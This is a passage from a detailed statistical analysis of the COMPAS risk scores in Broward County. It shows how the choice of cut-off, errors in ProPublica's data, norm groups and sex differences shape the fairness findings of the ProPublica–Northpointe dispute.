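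Northpointe and ProPublica were talking about different quantities. Northpointe's complaint about the level of the false positive rate was right. The rate is nearly three times as high at a cut-off of 5 as at 8 for Black defendants, and more than four times as high for white defendants. ProPublica answered with the ratio between the groups' rates, which rises when the cut-off moves from 5 to 8. Neither said much about the gap between the rates, which falls from 21 percentage points to 11. About half of the gap at 5 therefore comes from people whom COMPAS rated medium, and whether to include that half depends on whether a medium rating is a prediction of reoffending.

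ProPublica counted the medium band as flagged because of the line in Northpointe's guide about supervision agencies. That is a fair reading of the guide, but it does not show how a Broward judge deciding on pretrial release treated a 6. The outcomes give some independent support to a cut-off near 5. In Downey's (2018) notebook reanalysing the file, 54% of all defendants in the medium band reoffended, compared with 31% in the low band and 71% in the high band. If a flag is supposed to mean that a defendant is more likely than not to reoffend, the medium band as a whole just meets that standard.

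### Arguments that hold only at 5

In its more general reply to Northpointe, also from July 2016, ProPublica made an argument that depends entirely on the cut-off. It pointed out that COMPAS placed 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk category, although only 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants, although 39% reoffended. The software therefore appeared to overestimate the number of Black reoffenders and underestimate the number of white ones.

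At a cut-off of 4, COMPAS would have flagged 69% of Black defendants and 46% of white defendants, more than the share who reoffended in each group. At a cut-off of 6, it would have flagged 49% and 25%, less than the share who reoffended in each group. The contrast ProPublica described, with too many Black defendants flagged and too few white defendants, appears only at a cut-off of 5. COMPAS deciles rank people against a norm group, so there is no reason to expect the share of people above a given decile to match the share who reoffend.

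The same reply says that 45% of "higher risk" Black defendants were misclassified, compared with 23% of similarly scored white defendants. These figures are false positive rates, so they are percentages of the defendants who did not reoffend, not of those with higher scores. Among defendants with higher scores, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so misclassification in this group was more common for white defendants.

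A third argument uses the positive likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. It measures how much a flag should raise the odds that someone will reoffend. At a cut-off of 5, the ratio is 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, so a flag raises the odds more for a white defendant. A flagged white defendant is still less likely to reoffend than a flagged Black defendant, because white defendants have lower odds of reoffending before scores are considered. Those initial odds are 1,901 to 1,795, or 1.06, for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratios gives odds of 1.70 for flagged Black defendants, a probability of 63%, and 1.45 for flagged white defendants, or 59%. The ratios therefore do not support the conclusion in ProPublica's technical reply that a white defendant with a higher score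 is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score.

ProPublica responded to the charge that it had ignored base rates with a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to score 5 or more than white defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. This analysis also uses a cut-off, and ProPublica did not report the same regression for scores of 8 or more.

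The dispute was also about whose point of view matters. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that a score could be unbiased from the point of view of the person passing sentence and still be biased from the point of view of the defendant. In August 2016 Larson debated the question with abegong (2016), a data scientist who had posted an analysis of the file on the code-sharing site GitHub. Larson argued that anyone who uses the score will pick a threshold and treat the people above it more severely, so errors at a threshold are what count. He pointed out that in Northpointe's own tables, Black defendants had the higher false positive rate at every cut-off from 5 up. Abegong replied that unequal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an algorithm is biased in the statistical sense, and asked what ProPublica meant by "bias". Larson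 referred him to the published articles.

The figures from the cut-off of 5 have since become standard, and they are often quoted without the cut-off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that COMPAS labelled 44.9% of Black non-reoffenders and 23.5% of white non-reoffenders "high-risk". COMPAS's own labels for those people were "medium" or "high", and it labelled 16% of Black non-reoffenders and 5% of white non-reoffenders "high". *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) also uses a cut-off of 5 to convert the decile scores into a yes or no.

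### The results at all ten cut-offs

The ten decile scores give ten possible cut-offs, and the lowest flags everyone. Northpointe's critique included tables of the trade-offs at each cut-off, separately for Black and white defendants. The table below gives the rates for the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in ProPublica's file. Each cell lists the figure for Black defendants first.

| Cut-off | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
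|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.51, 0.39 | undefined |
| 2 | 0.89, 0.72 | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.83, 0.64 | 0.55, 0.46 | 0.77, 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.79, 0.58 | 0.89, 0.74 | 0.68, 0.47 | 0.58, 0.50 | 0.73, 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.69, 0.46 | 0.81, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.35 | 0.60, 0.54 | 0.69, 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.59, 0.35 | 0.72, 0.52 | 0.45, 0.23 | 0.63, 0.59 | 0.65, 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.49, 0.25 | 0.63, 0.41 | 0.34, 0.15 | 0.66, 0.64 | 0.62, 0.69 |
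| 7 | 0.39, 0.17 | 0.51, 0.29 | 0.25, 0.09 | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.59, 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.28, 0.11 | 0.39, 0.20 | 0.16, 0.05 | 0.72, 0.71 | 0.56, 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.26, 0.12 | 0.10, 0.03 | 0.74, 0.70 | 0.53, 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.08, 0.03 | 0.12, 0.05 | 0.03, 0.01 | 0.79, 0.70 | 0.51, 0.61 |

(The error in the file that *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* identified inflates the base rates. It shifts the predictive values in the table but barely moves the error rates.)

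At every cut-off from 2 to 10, the tool flags a larger share of Black non-reoffenders than of white non-reoffenders, and misses a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black reoffenders. ProPublica's conclusion about the direction of the errors therefore did not depend on its choice of 5. But the size of the disparity depends on the cut-off, and whether a stricter cut-off reduces or increases it depends on the starting cut-off. The cut-off also affects whether the tool comes close to predictive parity and which group gets the more accurate predictions.

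The direction is so stable because of how the two groups are spread across the scores. Downey's notebook gives the number of defendants at each decile:

| Decile score | Black defendants | White defendants | Black defendants per white defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 398 | 681 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 393 | 361 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 346 | 273 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 385 | 285 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 365 | 241 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 384 | 194 | 2.0 |
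| 7 | 400 | 143 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 359 | 114 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 380 | 98 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 286 | 64 | 4.5 |

Black defendants are spread fairly evenly across scores 1 to 9, while the number of white defendants falls as the score rises. The ratio in the last column increases at every step, as it did in the three-value example. With a perfectly calibrated score, this increase alone would determine the direction of the error-rate gaps. COMPAS is only approximately calibrated, but its departures from calibration are much too small to offset such a strong increase.

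### How the error rates change

Raising the cut-off from 5 to 8 reduces the false positive rate from 0.45 to 0.16 for Black defendants and from 0.23 to 0.05 for white defendants. The number of non-reoffenders flagged falls from 805 to about 290 among Black defendants and from 349 to about 80 among white defendants. The gap between the two rates halves, but their ratio rises from about 1.9 to about 3 because the rate falls proportionally more for white defendants, who have fewer high scores.

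The gap is widest at cut-offs of 4 and 5, where it is 21 points, and it narrows at lower and higher cut-offs. ProPublica's cut-off therefore produced close to the largest gap. Its critics' preferred cut-off of 8 produces a much smaller gap but close to the largest ratio. There is no evidence that either side chose its cut-off for this reason.

The gap between Black and white defendants' false negative rates is 10 points at a cut-off of 2, widens to 22 points at 6 and 7, and narrows to 7 points at 10. It is 20 points at 5 and 19 points at 8, although both groups' rates rise steeply over that range. At 8, the tool misses 61% of Black reoffenders and 80% of white reoffenders. ProPublica complained about the gaps in both false positives and false negatives. Raising the cut-off from 5 to 8, the start of the high band, would have halved the false positive gap but barely reduced the false negative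 gap.

Chouldechova gives two answers to critics who thought that only scores of 8 or higher should count as high risk. First, large differences in error rates remain at that cut-off. Second, missing so many reoffenders makes little sense for the agencies that use these tools, which generally treat missing a reoffender as worse than wrongly flagging someone. Published estimates of how much worse range from 2.6 times to more than 15 times. The second answer is a good argument against 8 as a general-purpose cut-off, but it is weaker where the flag leads to something as severe as detention, because a wrong flag then does more harm.

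The effect of raising the cut-off by one point depends on the starting score. *Algorithmic Fairness*, a chapter of the online course Elements of Data Science, calculates the rates for all 7,214 defendants at the lower cut-offs. Going from 2 to 3 removes the flag from 16% of non-reoffenders and 9% of reoffenders. Going from 4 to 5 removes it from 11% of non-reoffenders and 10% of reoffenders. The earlier step removes the flag from more non-reoffenders for each reoffender because people who scored 2 reoffended much less often than people who scored 4.

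No single cut-off gives Black and white defendants similar error rates, but using a different cut-off for each group does. At a cut-off of 4, white defendants have a false positive rate of 0.35 and a false negative rate of 0.36. At a cut-off of 6, Black defendants have rates of 0.34 and 0.37. However, the predictive values then differ, with 66% of flagged Black defendants and 54% of flagged white defendants reoffending.

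False positive rates rounded to two decimal places are too imprecise for calculating ratios at the highest cut-offs. At a cut-off of 10, the unrounded ratio is about 2.6, while the rounded rates of 0.03 and 0.01 give 3 and are consistent with anything from 1.7 to 7. At 8, the rounded rates give 3.2 and the unrounded ones just under 3, which agrees with ProPublica's "three times". The apparent peak at 9 is also mostly an effect of rounding, since the unrounded ratio is the same at 8 and 9. Only 64 white defendants scored 10, and about 19 of them did not reoffend, so a handful of different outcomes would noticeably change even the unrounded ratio at that cut-off.

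### How the predictive values change

Northpointe's defence relied on positive predictive values, and its strength also depends on the cut-off. The gap in these values between Black and white defendants is 9 points at a cut-off of 2, 4 points at 5, and 1 point at 7 and 8, but it widens to 9 points again at 10. The value is higher for Black defendants at every cut-off, so a flag was, if anything, a slightly stronger sign of a future arrest for a Black defendant than for a white one.

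Chouldechova concludes that, allowing for sampling error, COMPAS satisfies predictive parity at cut-offs of 5 and above (which the paper writes as scores greater than 4). At 7 and 8 the values are nearly equal. At 5 the gap is 3.8 points, just within the 95% margin of error of plus or minus 3.9, calculated from ProPublica's counts by the usual method. With the same percentages and a somewhat larger dataset, the difference would have been statistically significant. At 4 parity fails, because the gap is 6 points and the margin is 3.5. At 10 the gap is 9 points, as large as at 2, but so few white defendants remain that the margin has grown to about 12 points. The finding of parity at 10 therefore means only that there are too few people to detect a difference.

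The gaps at the two ends have different causes. At a cut-off of 2, a larger share of the flagged white defendants have scores of 2, 3 or 4, which lowers the group's average. A perfectly calibrated score would produce much the same gap. At a cut-off of 10, everyone flagged has the same score, so the mix of scores cannot explain the gap. Either a 10 meant something different for the two groups or the gap arose by chance, and the counts are too small to tell which.

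The negative predictive values are less favourable to the tool. At a cut-off of 2, 77% of unflagged Black defendants and 79% of unflagged white defendants were not arrested again, a gap of 2 percentage points. The gap grows to 6 points at a cut-off of 5 and about 10 points at a cut-off of 10. It would reach 12 points, the difference between the base rates, if the cut-off were so high that no one was flagged.

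The cut-offs with the closest positive predictive values do not have close negative predictive values. At 8, flagged people reoffended at nearly equal rates (72% and 71%), but 44% of unflagged Black defendants reoffended, compared with 35% of unflagged white defendants. Which of these figures should concern an agency depends on how it uses the score. An agency that gives flagged people extra scrutiny can use the positive predictive value to check whether that scrutiny is equally well founded in both groups. If it releases people because they are not flagged, it needs the negative predictive value to work out how often they reoffend.

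No row of the table makes both values equal. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) treats the Broward deciles as if they were calibrated for both groups and looks for the most accurate rule that would make both values equal. The resulting rule differs by race. It flags Black defendants who score 5 or more, but no single cut-off on the deciles produces the rule needed for white defendants. The nearest one is 6.

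### Which group gets the more accurate predictions

ProPublica wrote that COMPAS "correctly predicted recidivism" at roughly the same rate for both groups, 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. Those are positive predictive values. Overall accuracy was higher for white defendants. At a cut-off of 5, COMPAS correctly classified 1,644 of 2,454 white defendants (67.0%) and 2,359 of 3,696 Black defendants (63.8%). *Bias and Fairness in Automated Decision Systems*, a set of university course notes, reports the same two accuracy figures from the raw file.

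The order changes again at low cut-offs. The next table gives both groups' accuracy and two ratios for the rule of thumb discussed below.

| Cut-off | Accuracy, Black defendants | Accuracy, white defendants | Unflagged share, Black ÷ white | Flagged share, white ÷ Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.39 | undefined | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
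| 4 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.34 |

Predictions are more accurate for Black defendants at cut-offs of 1 and 2, about equally accurate for both groups at 3, and more accurate for white defendants from 4 upwards. The advantage had to switch from Black to white defendants somewhere between flagging everyone and flagging no one. Flagging everyone is correct for the 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants who reoffend, while flagging no one is correct for the 49% and 61% who do not.

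It is therefore misleading to treat higher accuracy for white defendants as evidence that COMPAS knows more about them. With no tool at all, an official who guessed that no white defendant would reoffend would be right 61% of the time. The best blanket guess for Black defendants, that they all would, is right only 51% of the time. At a cut-off of 5, COMPAS improves on these guesses by 6 points for white defendants and 12 points for Black defendants. At a cut-off of 10, it improves on the blanket guess for white defendants by just 1 point. (Measured across all cut-offs together, it ranks the members of each group about equally well.)

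For both groups, accuracy peaks at a cut-off of 6. Raising the cut-off by one point improves accuracy if fewer than half of the people who lose their flag reoffended. In both groups, fewer than half of the people who scored 5 reoffended, while at least half of those who scored 6 did. Accuracy at 6 is less than one percentage point higher than at ProPublica's cut-off of 5 in each group. The choice between the two cut-offs determines whether the 365 Black and 241 white defendants who scored 5 are flagged.

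### The four-fifths rule as an illustration

American agencies that enforce employment law use a rule of thumb to spot possible discrimination. A hiring procedure deserves a closer look if one group is hired at less than four fifths of the rate of the most successful group. The rule does not govern bail or sentencing, but applying it to the Broward scores is still instructive because it needs only selection rates, which Downey's counts give exactly.

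The rule compares groups' rates of a favourable outcome, which for a defendant hoping to be released is not being flagged. At a cut-off of 5, 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants are not flagged, a ratio of 0.63, below the 0.80 that the rule requires. At 8, the shares are 72% and 89%, and the ratio is 0.81. The tool fails at every cut-off from 2 to 7 and passes from 8 upwards. COMPAS's high band also starts at 8, so the tool fails under ProPublica's reading of the bands and passes, by about one percentage point, under its critics' reading.

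The ratio between the flagged shares changes in the opposite direction. Black defendants are 1.7 times as likely as white defendants to be flagged at a cut-off of 5, 2.5 times at 8 and 3.0 times at 10. (The two-digit selection rates in the earlier table would give 2.7 at 10.) Where a flag brings a benefit, as in the Wisconsin reentry programme that accepts only people with medium or high scores, the rule must be applied to these shares, and white defendants become the group at a disadvantage. Their rate is 0.59 of the Black rate at a cut-off of 5 and 0.41 at 8. Apart from flagging everyone, only a cut-off of 2 would pass.

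If the flag leads to detention, an agency that raised its cut-off from 5 to 8 could report that it had brought the tool within the four-fifths rule. If the flag instead gave access to a treatment programme, the same change would move the tool further outside the rule.

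## Reanalyses of data errors, norm groups and wide bands

The Broward results depend not only on the cut-off but also on which people ProPublica included in the dataset, whether it used Northpointe's deciles unchanged, and whether it analysed ten scores or three bands. The economist Matias Barenstein showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had assembled the dataset incorrectly.

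### Too many reoffenders in the two-year file

The Broward assessments run to the end of December 2014, and the criminal records stop on 1 April 2016. Anyone assessed after 1 April 2014 therefore had less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica meant to drop these people, but its rule kept anyone who had two years of follow-up or a new arrest within two years. A man assessed in July 2014 stayed in the file if police arrested him again that autumn, but was dropped if he had no new arrest before the records stopped.

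Barenstein found the problem by counting defendants by week of assessment. The weekly counts fell sharply after 1 April 2014 but did not reach zero. All 998 people assessed after that date reoffended, compared with between 35% and 38% in each earlier quarter.

Removing those 998 people lowers the number of reoffenders from 3,251 of 7,214 to 2,253 of 6,216, and the base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. Barenstein checked the result with a survival analysis, which can include people with short follow-up because it counts each person only for the time observed. The estimated two-year recidivism rate was 34% among all 10,331 defendants with usable records, 37% in the corrected file and 46% in ProPublica's.

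The correction removes 998 reoffenders, of whom 623 were flagged at a cut-off of 5 and 375 were not. The false positive rate cannot change because it is calculated only from non-reoffenders, and COMPAS flagged 1,282 of these 3,963 people both before and after the correction. The false negative rate moves only from 37.4% to 37.3%, because COMPAS flagged 62% of the removed reoffenders and 63% of the others. The predictive values change more because they are calculated from both reoffenders and non-reoffenders. The positive predictive value falls from 61% to 52%, and the negative predictive value rises from 69% to 76%.

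The next table gives the percentages by race, calculated from Barenstein's counts.

| Measure at a cut-off of 5 | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4 | 42.8 | 39.4 | 30.2 |
| False positive rate | 44.8 | 44.8 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| False negative rate | 28.0 | 27.9 | 47.7 | 48.8 |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0 | 54.6 | 59.1 | 48.6 |
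| Negative predictive value | 65.0 | 72.5 | 71.2 | 78.4 |
| Accuracy | 63.8 | 62.4 | 67.0 | 68.9 |

ProPublica's main finding, the difference in error rates, still holds after the correction, but Northpointe's defence is weaker. The gap in positive predictive values grows from 3.8 to 6.0 percentage points (95% margin of error ±4.4). Chouldechova's conclusion that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity at a cut-off of 5 therefore does not hold on the corrected data.

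ProPublica's argument that COMPAS flagged too many Black defendants and too few white ones also fails. In the corrected file, 43% of Black defendants reoffended and COMPAS flagged 57%, while 30% of white defendants reoffended and COMPAS flagged 32%. COMPAS therefore flagged too many defendants in both groups.

The case for 5 as a "more likely than not" cut-off also disappears. Barenstein estimated by eye the score at which reoffenders begin to outnumber non-reoffenders, and it rises from about 5.3 to about 6.9. On that estimate, most people who scored 5 or 6 did not reoffend. For white defendants, a cut-off of 5 is now slightly less accurate than guessing that nobody will reoffend, which would be right 69.8% of the time. (Accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so an agency that worries more about missed reoffenders could still find the flag useful.)

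Melissa Hamilton (2019) points out in *Debating Algorithmic Fairness* that Northpointe's preferred measure, the positive predictive value, depends heavily on the base rate, while ProPublica's, the false positive rate, does not. The error in the file therefore distorted Northpointe's figures but not ProPublica's. It favoured Northpointe, yet neither the company nor Flores and colleagues noticed it when they reanalysed the data. Hamilton used the same dataset so that a different sample could not explain any difference in results, and her analysis therefore contains the same error.

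### Other doubts about the records and the inputs

Barenstein's correction does not fix other flaws in ProPublica's data. ProPublica checked 400 of its matches between scores and criminal records and found that 3.75% were wrong, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. ProPublica also left out the 756 people with the highest identification numbers, and Barenstein could not establish why. Someone who moved to another state and was arrested there may count as a non-reoffender.

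The scores may also contain errors. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, found many defendants with long criminal histories but low scores. Typing mistakes in the questionnaire could explain these cases, but so could legitimate inputs that the researchers lacked. Nobody outside the company can check the calculation.

Rudin and colleagues also dispute the regression in which ProPublica found higher scores for Black defendants than for otherwise similar white ones. Such a regression has to assume how the score depends on age, and ProPublica sorted people into three broad age groups. In the Broward data, the lowest raw score at each age follows a curve, although Northpointe's documentation describes a straight-line relationship. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age component, they found that the scores did not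 necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. This does not show that race has no other influence, because they had none of the answers on work, education or drug use. Their criticism does not affect the false positive rates, which involve no assumption about age. They also found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

Some inputs can widen group differences without improving prediction much. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, added information about defendants' neighbourhoods to models of the Broward scores. Neighbourhood accounted for 19% to 24% of the gap in raw scores between Black and white defendants, but adding it to a model of reoffending changed the share of correct predictions by less than 0.05 percentage points. Jabri could not see COMPAS's formula, so neighbourhood may be a proxy for questionnaire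 answers about friends and surroundings.

### One decile, several raw scores

Deciles depend on the norm group, so a fixed cut-off at decile 5 may fall at different raw scores in different norm groups. In the composite group of the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, decile 4 on the general scale ends at a raw score of −0.40. If an agency switched to a norm group whose members all scored 0.2 lower, only about a quarter of a standard deviation, decile 4 would end at −0.60. A man with a raw score of −0.50 would then move from decile 4 to decile 5, and from low to medium risk, without any change in his answers.

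The Wisconsin corrections department's draft *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups* compared 17,593 assessments of people under community supervision and 3,546 assessments of prisoners with the composite norm group. Scores were generally lower in the community group than in the composite, and higher in the prison group. A given raw score would therefore fall in a higher decile against a community-only norm group than against a prison-only one.

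The composite group consists of assessments from 2004 and 2005, of which probation agencies supplied 53%, prisons and parole agencies 34%, and jails 14%. The jail assessments came only from Michigan and Ohio, and the probation assessments only from New York. None of the group's assessments came from Florida. The Wisconsin draft recommended comparing people with earlier Wisconsin assessments instead and adding new ones every August. That would make the comparison more local, but the raw score at the boundary of decile 5 could change from year to year while the official cut-off stayed the same.

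Agencies can also move the bands. According to Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a question-and-answer document for prospective customers, a rural community might start the high band on the violence scale at 7, while a large city might keep it at 8 or consider 9. The document also reports that local studies had found no statistically significant deviations from the national norm groups, which does not fit well with the shifts in Wisconsin.

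In 2016, Northpointe objected to ProPublica's analysis on the grounds that the Broward deciles might be based on different norm groups, which would change where the line between "low" and "not low" fell. ProPublica answered that it had used the low, medium and high labels that Northpointe's software assigned. That answer is sufficient for assessing how the labels shown to Broward's judges performed, but it does not establish that the labels applied one standard to everyone, which would require knowing the norm group behind each score.

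It is unclear from the documents in the dispute which norm group Broward used. Rudin and colleagues describe the deciles as normalised to a local population, but 20% of these defendants would not have scored 1 if the norm group had resembled them. The raw scores can be used to check whether defendants were compared with different norm groups. If two defendants have the same raw score on the same scale but different deciles, either their norm groups differed or one of the records is wrong. Norm groups could explain the racial gap in error rates only if the choice of group varied with race, and Northpointe offered no evidence that it did.

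### What three bands discard

Grouping decile scores into three risk bands removes the differences between scores within each band. A defendant who scored 5 and one who scored 7 are both "medium", and the only cut-offs left for separating people are 5 and 8.

Grouping scores into bands also makes a score look less calibrated than it is. In the low band, 43% of white defendants and 26% of Black defendants in Broward had the lowest possible score. In the medium band, 25% of white defendants and 35% of Black defendants scored 7. Even if each decile corresponded to the same reoffending rate for both groups, Black defendants would reoffend more often within each of these two bands.

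The width of the low band affects one of ProPublica's findings. High-band white defendants reoffended at 3.6 times the rate of low-band white defendants, while the ratio for Black defendants was 3.0. ProPublica concluded that the score performed differently for the two groups, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A wide low band would by itself produce some of that difference, because Black defendants in the band had higher scores than white defendants in it and were therefore a riskier baseline.

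ProPublica used concordance to measure how well COMPAS ranks people. Concordance is related to the AUC but accounts for when people reoffend. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the person who reoffended first had the higher score. For the three bands, concordance was 63.6% overall and about 62% within each racial group. Northpointe's critique reported better figures for the decile scores, with AUCs of 0.69 to 0.70.

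The bands explain only part of the difference. When ProPublica ran the same analysis on the same people with deciles instead of bands, concordance rose only to 66.4%. The AUC calculated from the Broward error rates is about 0.69 for both Black and white defendants with all ten deciles. With only the cut-offs at 5 and 8, it falls to about 0.67 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Both comparisons suggest that using bands lowers concordance or AUC by two to four points.

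The rest comes from the samples and the methods. ProPublica's concordance figures cover more than 10,000 defendants, including people with less than two years of follow-up, and exclude time spent in custody. An AUC from the two-year file counts a rearrest after a week the same as one after 23 months. Northpointe complained that its best AUCs came from the sample of people with complete case records, and that ProPublica's other samples gave lower figures. ProPublica accepted that the results differed but said it had used the most complete data each technique allowed. Northpointe's earlier study had found a concordance of 68%. Baumgartner's *The Impact of Model Output Transformations on ROC* cites evidence that studies by a tool's designers tend to report much better predictive validity than independent ones.

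Northpointe and ProPublica also disagreed about the ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off. Northpointe presented nearly identical curves for Black and white defendants, but ProPublica pointed out that the company had smoothed them. Smoothing suits a continuous score, but a decile score has only ten possible cut-offs, and the unsmoothed curves showed visible differences between the groups.

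### The violent scale, and how few people score 10

Northpointe's critique included the same cut-off tables for the violent recidivism scale. At a cut-off of 5, the false positive rate is 0.38 for Black defendants and 0.18 for white defendants. At 8, the rates are 0.10 and 0.03. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 7, while the ratio rises from about 2.1 to somewhere between 2.7 and 4.2, depending on how the two small rates were rounded. The gap also falls and the ratio also rises on the general scale, so the pattern is not limited to one set of scores.

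Violent arrests are much rarer than arrests in general, which keeps the violent scale's positive predictive values low. ProPublica found that 20% of the people flagged on the violent scale at a cut-off of 5 had a violent arrest within two years, compared with 61% on the general scale for any arrest.

At a cut-off of 10, the highest possible score, the positive predictive value for violent reoffending among white defendants is 0.14. This is lower than the value for flagged defendants generally, but it rests on only some 20 people, about 1% of roughly 2,260 white defendants. The rounded figures fit two violent reoffenders among 14 people, three among 22 or four among 29. If there were three among 22, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 33%, and one more arrest would have raised the value from 14% to 18%. These are too few cases to tell whether a score of 10 indicates a higher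 risk than a 5, or whether it indicates the same risk for Black and white defendants. Hamilton lists statistical significance among the matters neglected in the 2016 debate, and it matters most at cut-offs that flag so few people.

The violent data have their own problems. Barenstein found that ProPublica had made the same follow-up mistake in the violent file, so its predictive values are probably too high, although the extra reoffenders do not affect the false positive rates. ProPublica also kept people in this file for whom it had found no matching criminal case, although it had removed them from the general file. The smaller violent file that ProPublica published leaves out everyone who committed only a non-violent new offence, although those people should count as non-reoffenders on the violent scale. False positive rates calculated from the smaller file are probably too low, because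 the missing people are likely to have had higher scores than people who were never rearrested.

### Women and men

The comparison between women and men reverses the pattern in the racial dispute. The *Algorithmic Fairness* chapter of Allen Downey's *Elements of Data Science* applies ProPublica's cut-off of 5 to the 5,819 men and 1,395 women in the uncorrected file. The figures are percentages.

| Measure at a cut-off of 5 | Men | Women |
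|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 47.3 | 35.7 |
| False positive rate | 32.4 | 32.1 |
| False negative rate | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| Positive predictive value | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| Negative predictive value | 67.0 | 75.7 |

The differences in error rates between women and men are well within sampling error, so COMPAS comes close to equalised odds between the sexes and passes the test that ProPublica applied to race. It fails Northpointe's test because the positive predictive values differ by 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. At every score, women reoffended less often than men. Downey estimates that women received scores one or two points higher than men with the same actual risk.

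Downey calculates that men would need a cut-off of about 4.4 and women one of about 7.8 for each sex to have the predictive values that the whole file has at a cut-off of 5. The chapter gives these as 3.4 and 6.8 because it defines the cut-off as the highest unflagged score. The values are interpolated, since nobody can score 4.4, but they show the size of the adjustment. Error rates would then no longer be nearly equal between the sexes. The false positive rates would be 39% for men and 9% for women, and the tool would miss 31% of male reoffenders and 74% of female ones.

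Correcting the file lowers the predictive values for both sexes. It removes 816 men and 182 women, all reoffenders, which lowers the base rates to 39% for men and 26% for women. If the women removed had scores like those of other female reoffenders, about 40% of the women flagged at a cut-off of 5 reoffended.

The difference between women and men remains when the cut-off is raised. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women in the high band reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, and warned that officials reading the score might overlook this difference. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Research Outreach, a magazine that summarises academic work, describes a further study by Melissa Hamilton of 6,172 Broward arrestees and reports that being male is a stronger predictor of reoffending than other variables commonly included in risk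 tools.

Eric Loomis argued in the Wisconsin case that COMPAS violated due process by taking sex into account. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, the state supreme court replied that a tool which does not distinguish between men and women "will misclassify both genders". A tool that ignores sex will overstate a woman's risk whenever a man with the same record would be more likely to reoffend.

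Under the default in Northpointe's 2012 guide, COMPAS compares each person's raw score with those of a norm group of the same sex. If women's raw scores tend to be lower, a woman needs a lower raw score than a man to reach the same decile. Separate norm groups would therefore tend to flag similar shares of women and men, whatever their actual risk. In Broward, COMPAS flagged 42% of women and 47% of men, which is consistent with separate norm groups. A single norm group could also produce this result if the equation gave too little weight to sex. Comparing raw scores with deciles for each sex could show which explanation is right.

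Another remedy is to build a separate equation for each sex. In *Comparing meters to yards*, Zachary Hamilton tested several ways of constructing a tool on data from 241,596 young people in ten states. Tools that ignored sex were likely to overclassify girls, and adding more girls to the sample or weighting the sexes equally led to similar problems. Developing the tool separately for each sex produced predictive parity. Separate equations can estimate a girl's chance of reoffending from the factors that predict it among girls, whereas separate norm groups only change whom she is ranked against.

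## Studies that choose cut-offs by cost or to equalise a measure

An agency can change a risk tool's results without changing anyone's score, either by moving the cut-off for everyone or by setting different cut-offs for different groups. Researchers have worked out which cut-offs minimise the total cost of mistakes, and how those cut-offs have to change if groups must also have equal error rates or equal predictive values.

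### From costs to a cut-off

Suppose a defendant has a probability r of reoffending if released. Detention is a mistake with probability 1 − r, and release is a mistake with probability r. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive (here a needless detention) and C_FN for the cost of a false negative (a missed reoffence). Detention has the lower expected cost when

(1 − r) × C_FP < r × C_FN

which rearranges to

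r > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

The cut-off depends only on how bad a missed reoffence is relative to a needless detention. If they are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a missed reoffence is three times as bad, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies and Goel, derives the same rule slightly differently. It assigns a cost to every detention, even one that prevents a crime, and sets the cut-off at the cost of a detention divided by the value of preventing a crime. The paper describes a 25% cut-off as a willingness to detain four people to prevent one violent crime. This matches the three-to-one ratio, because out of four people with a 25% risk, on average one would have reoffended and three would not.

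The rule assumes that the risk estimate is accurate, that the costs are the same for everyone, and that the decision maker cares only about the average cost, not how much costs vary.

### The costs that cut-offs of 5 and 8 imply

The formula also works in reverse. An agency that flags people at a decile score of 5 must think that a person with a 5 is risky enough to flag and a person with a 4 is not. Its probability cut-off therefore lies somewhere between the reoffending rates at those two scores. In ProPublica's Broward file, about 43% of the Black and white defendants with a 4 reoffended, and about 47% of those with a 5. The rates were about 60% at 7 and 69% at 8. (All four are estimates from rounded figures and could be off by a point or two.)

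| Cut-off | Implied probability cut-off | Cost of a missed reoffence, as a multiple of the cost of a wrong flag | The same, corrected file |
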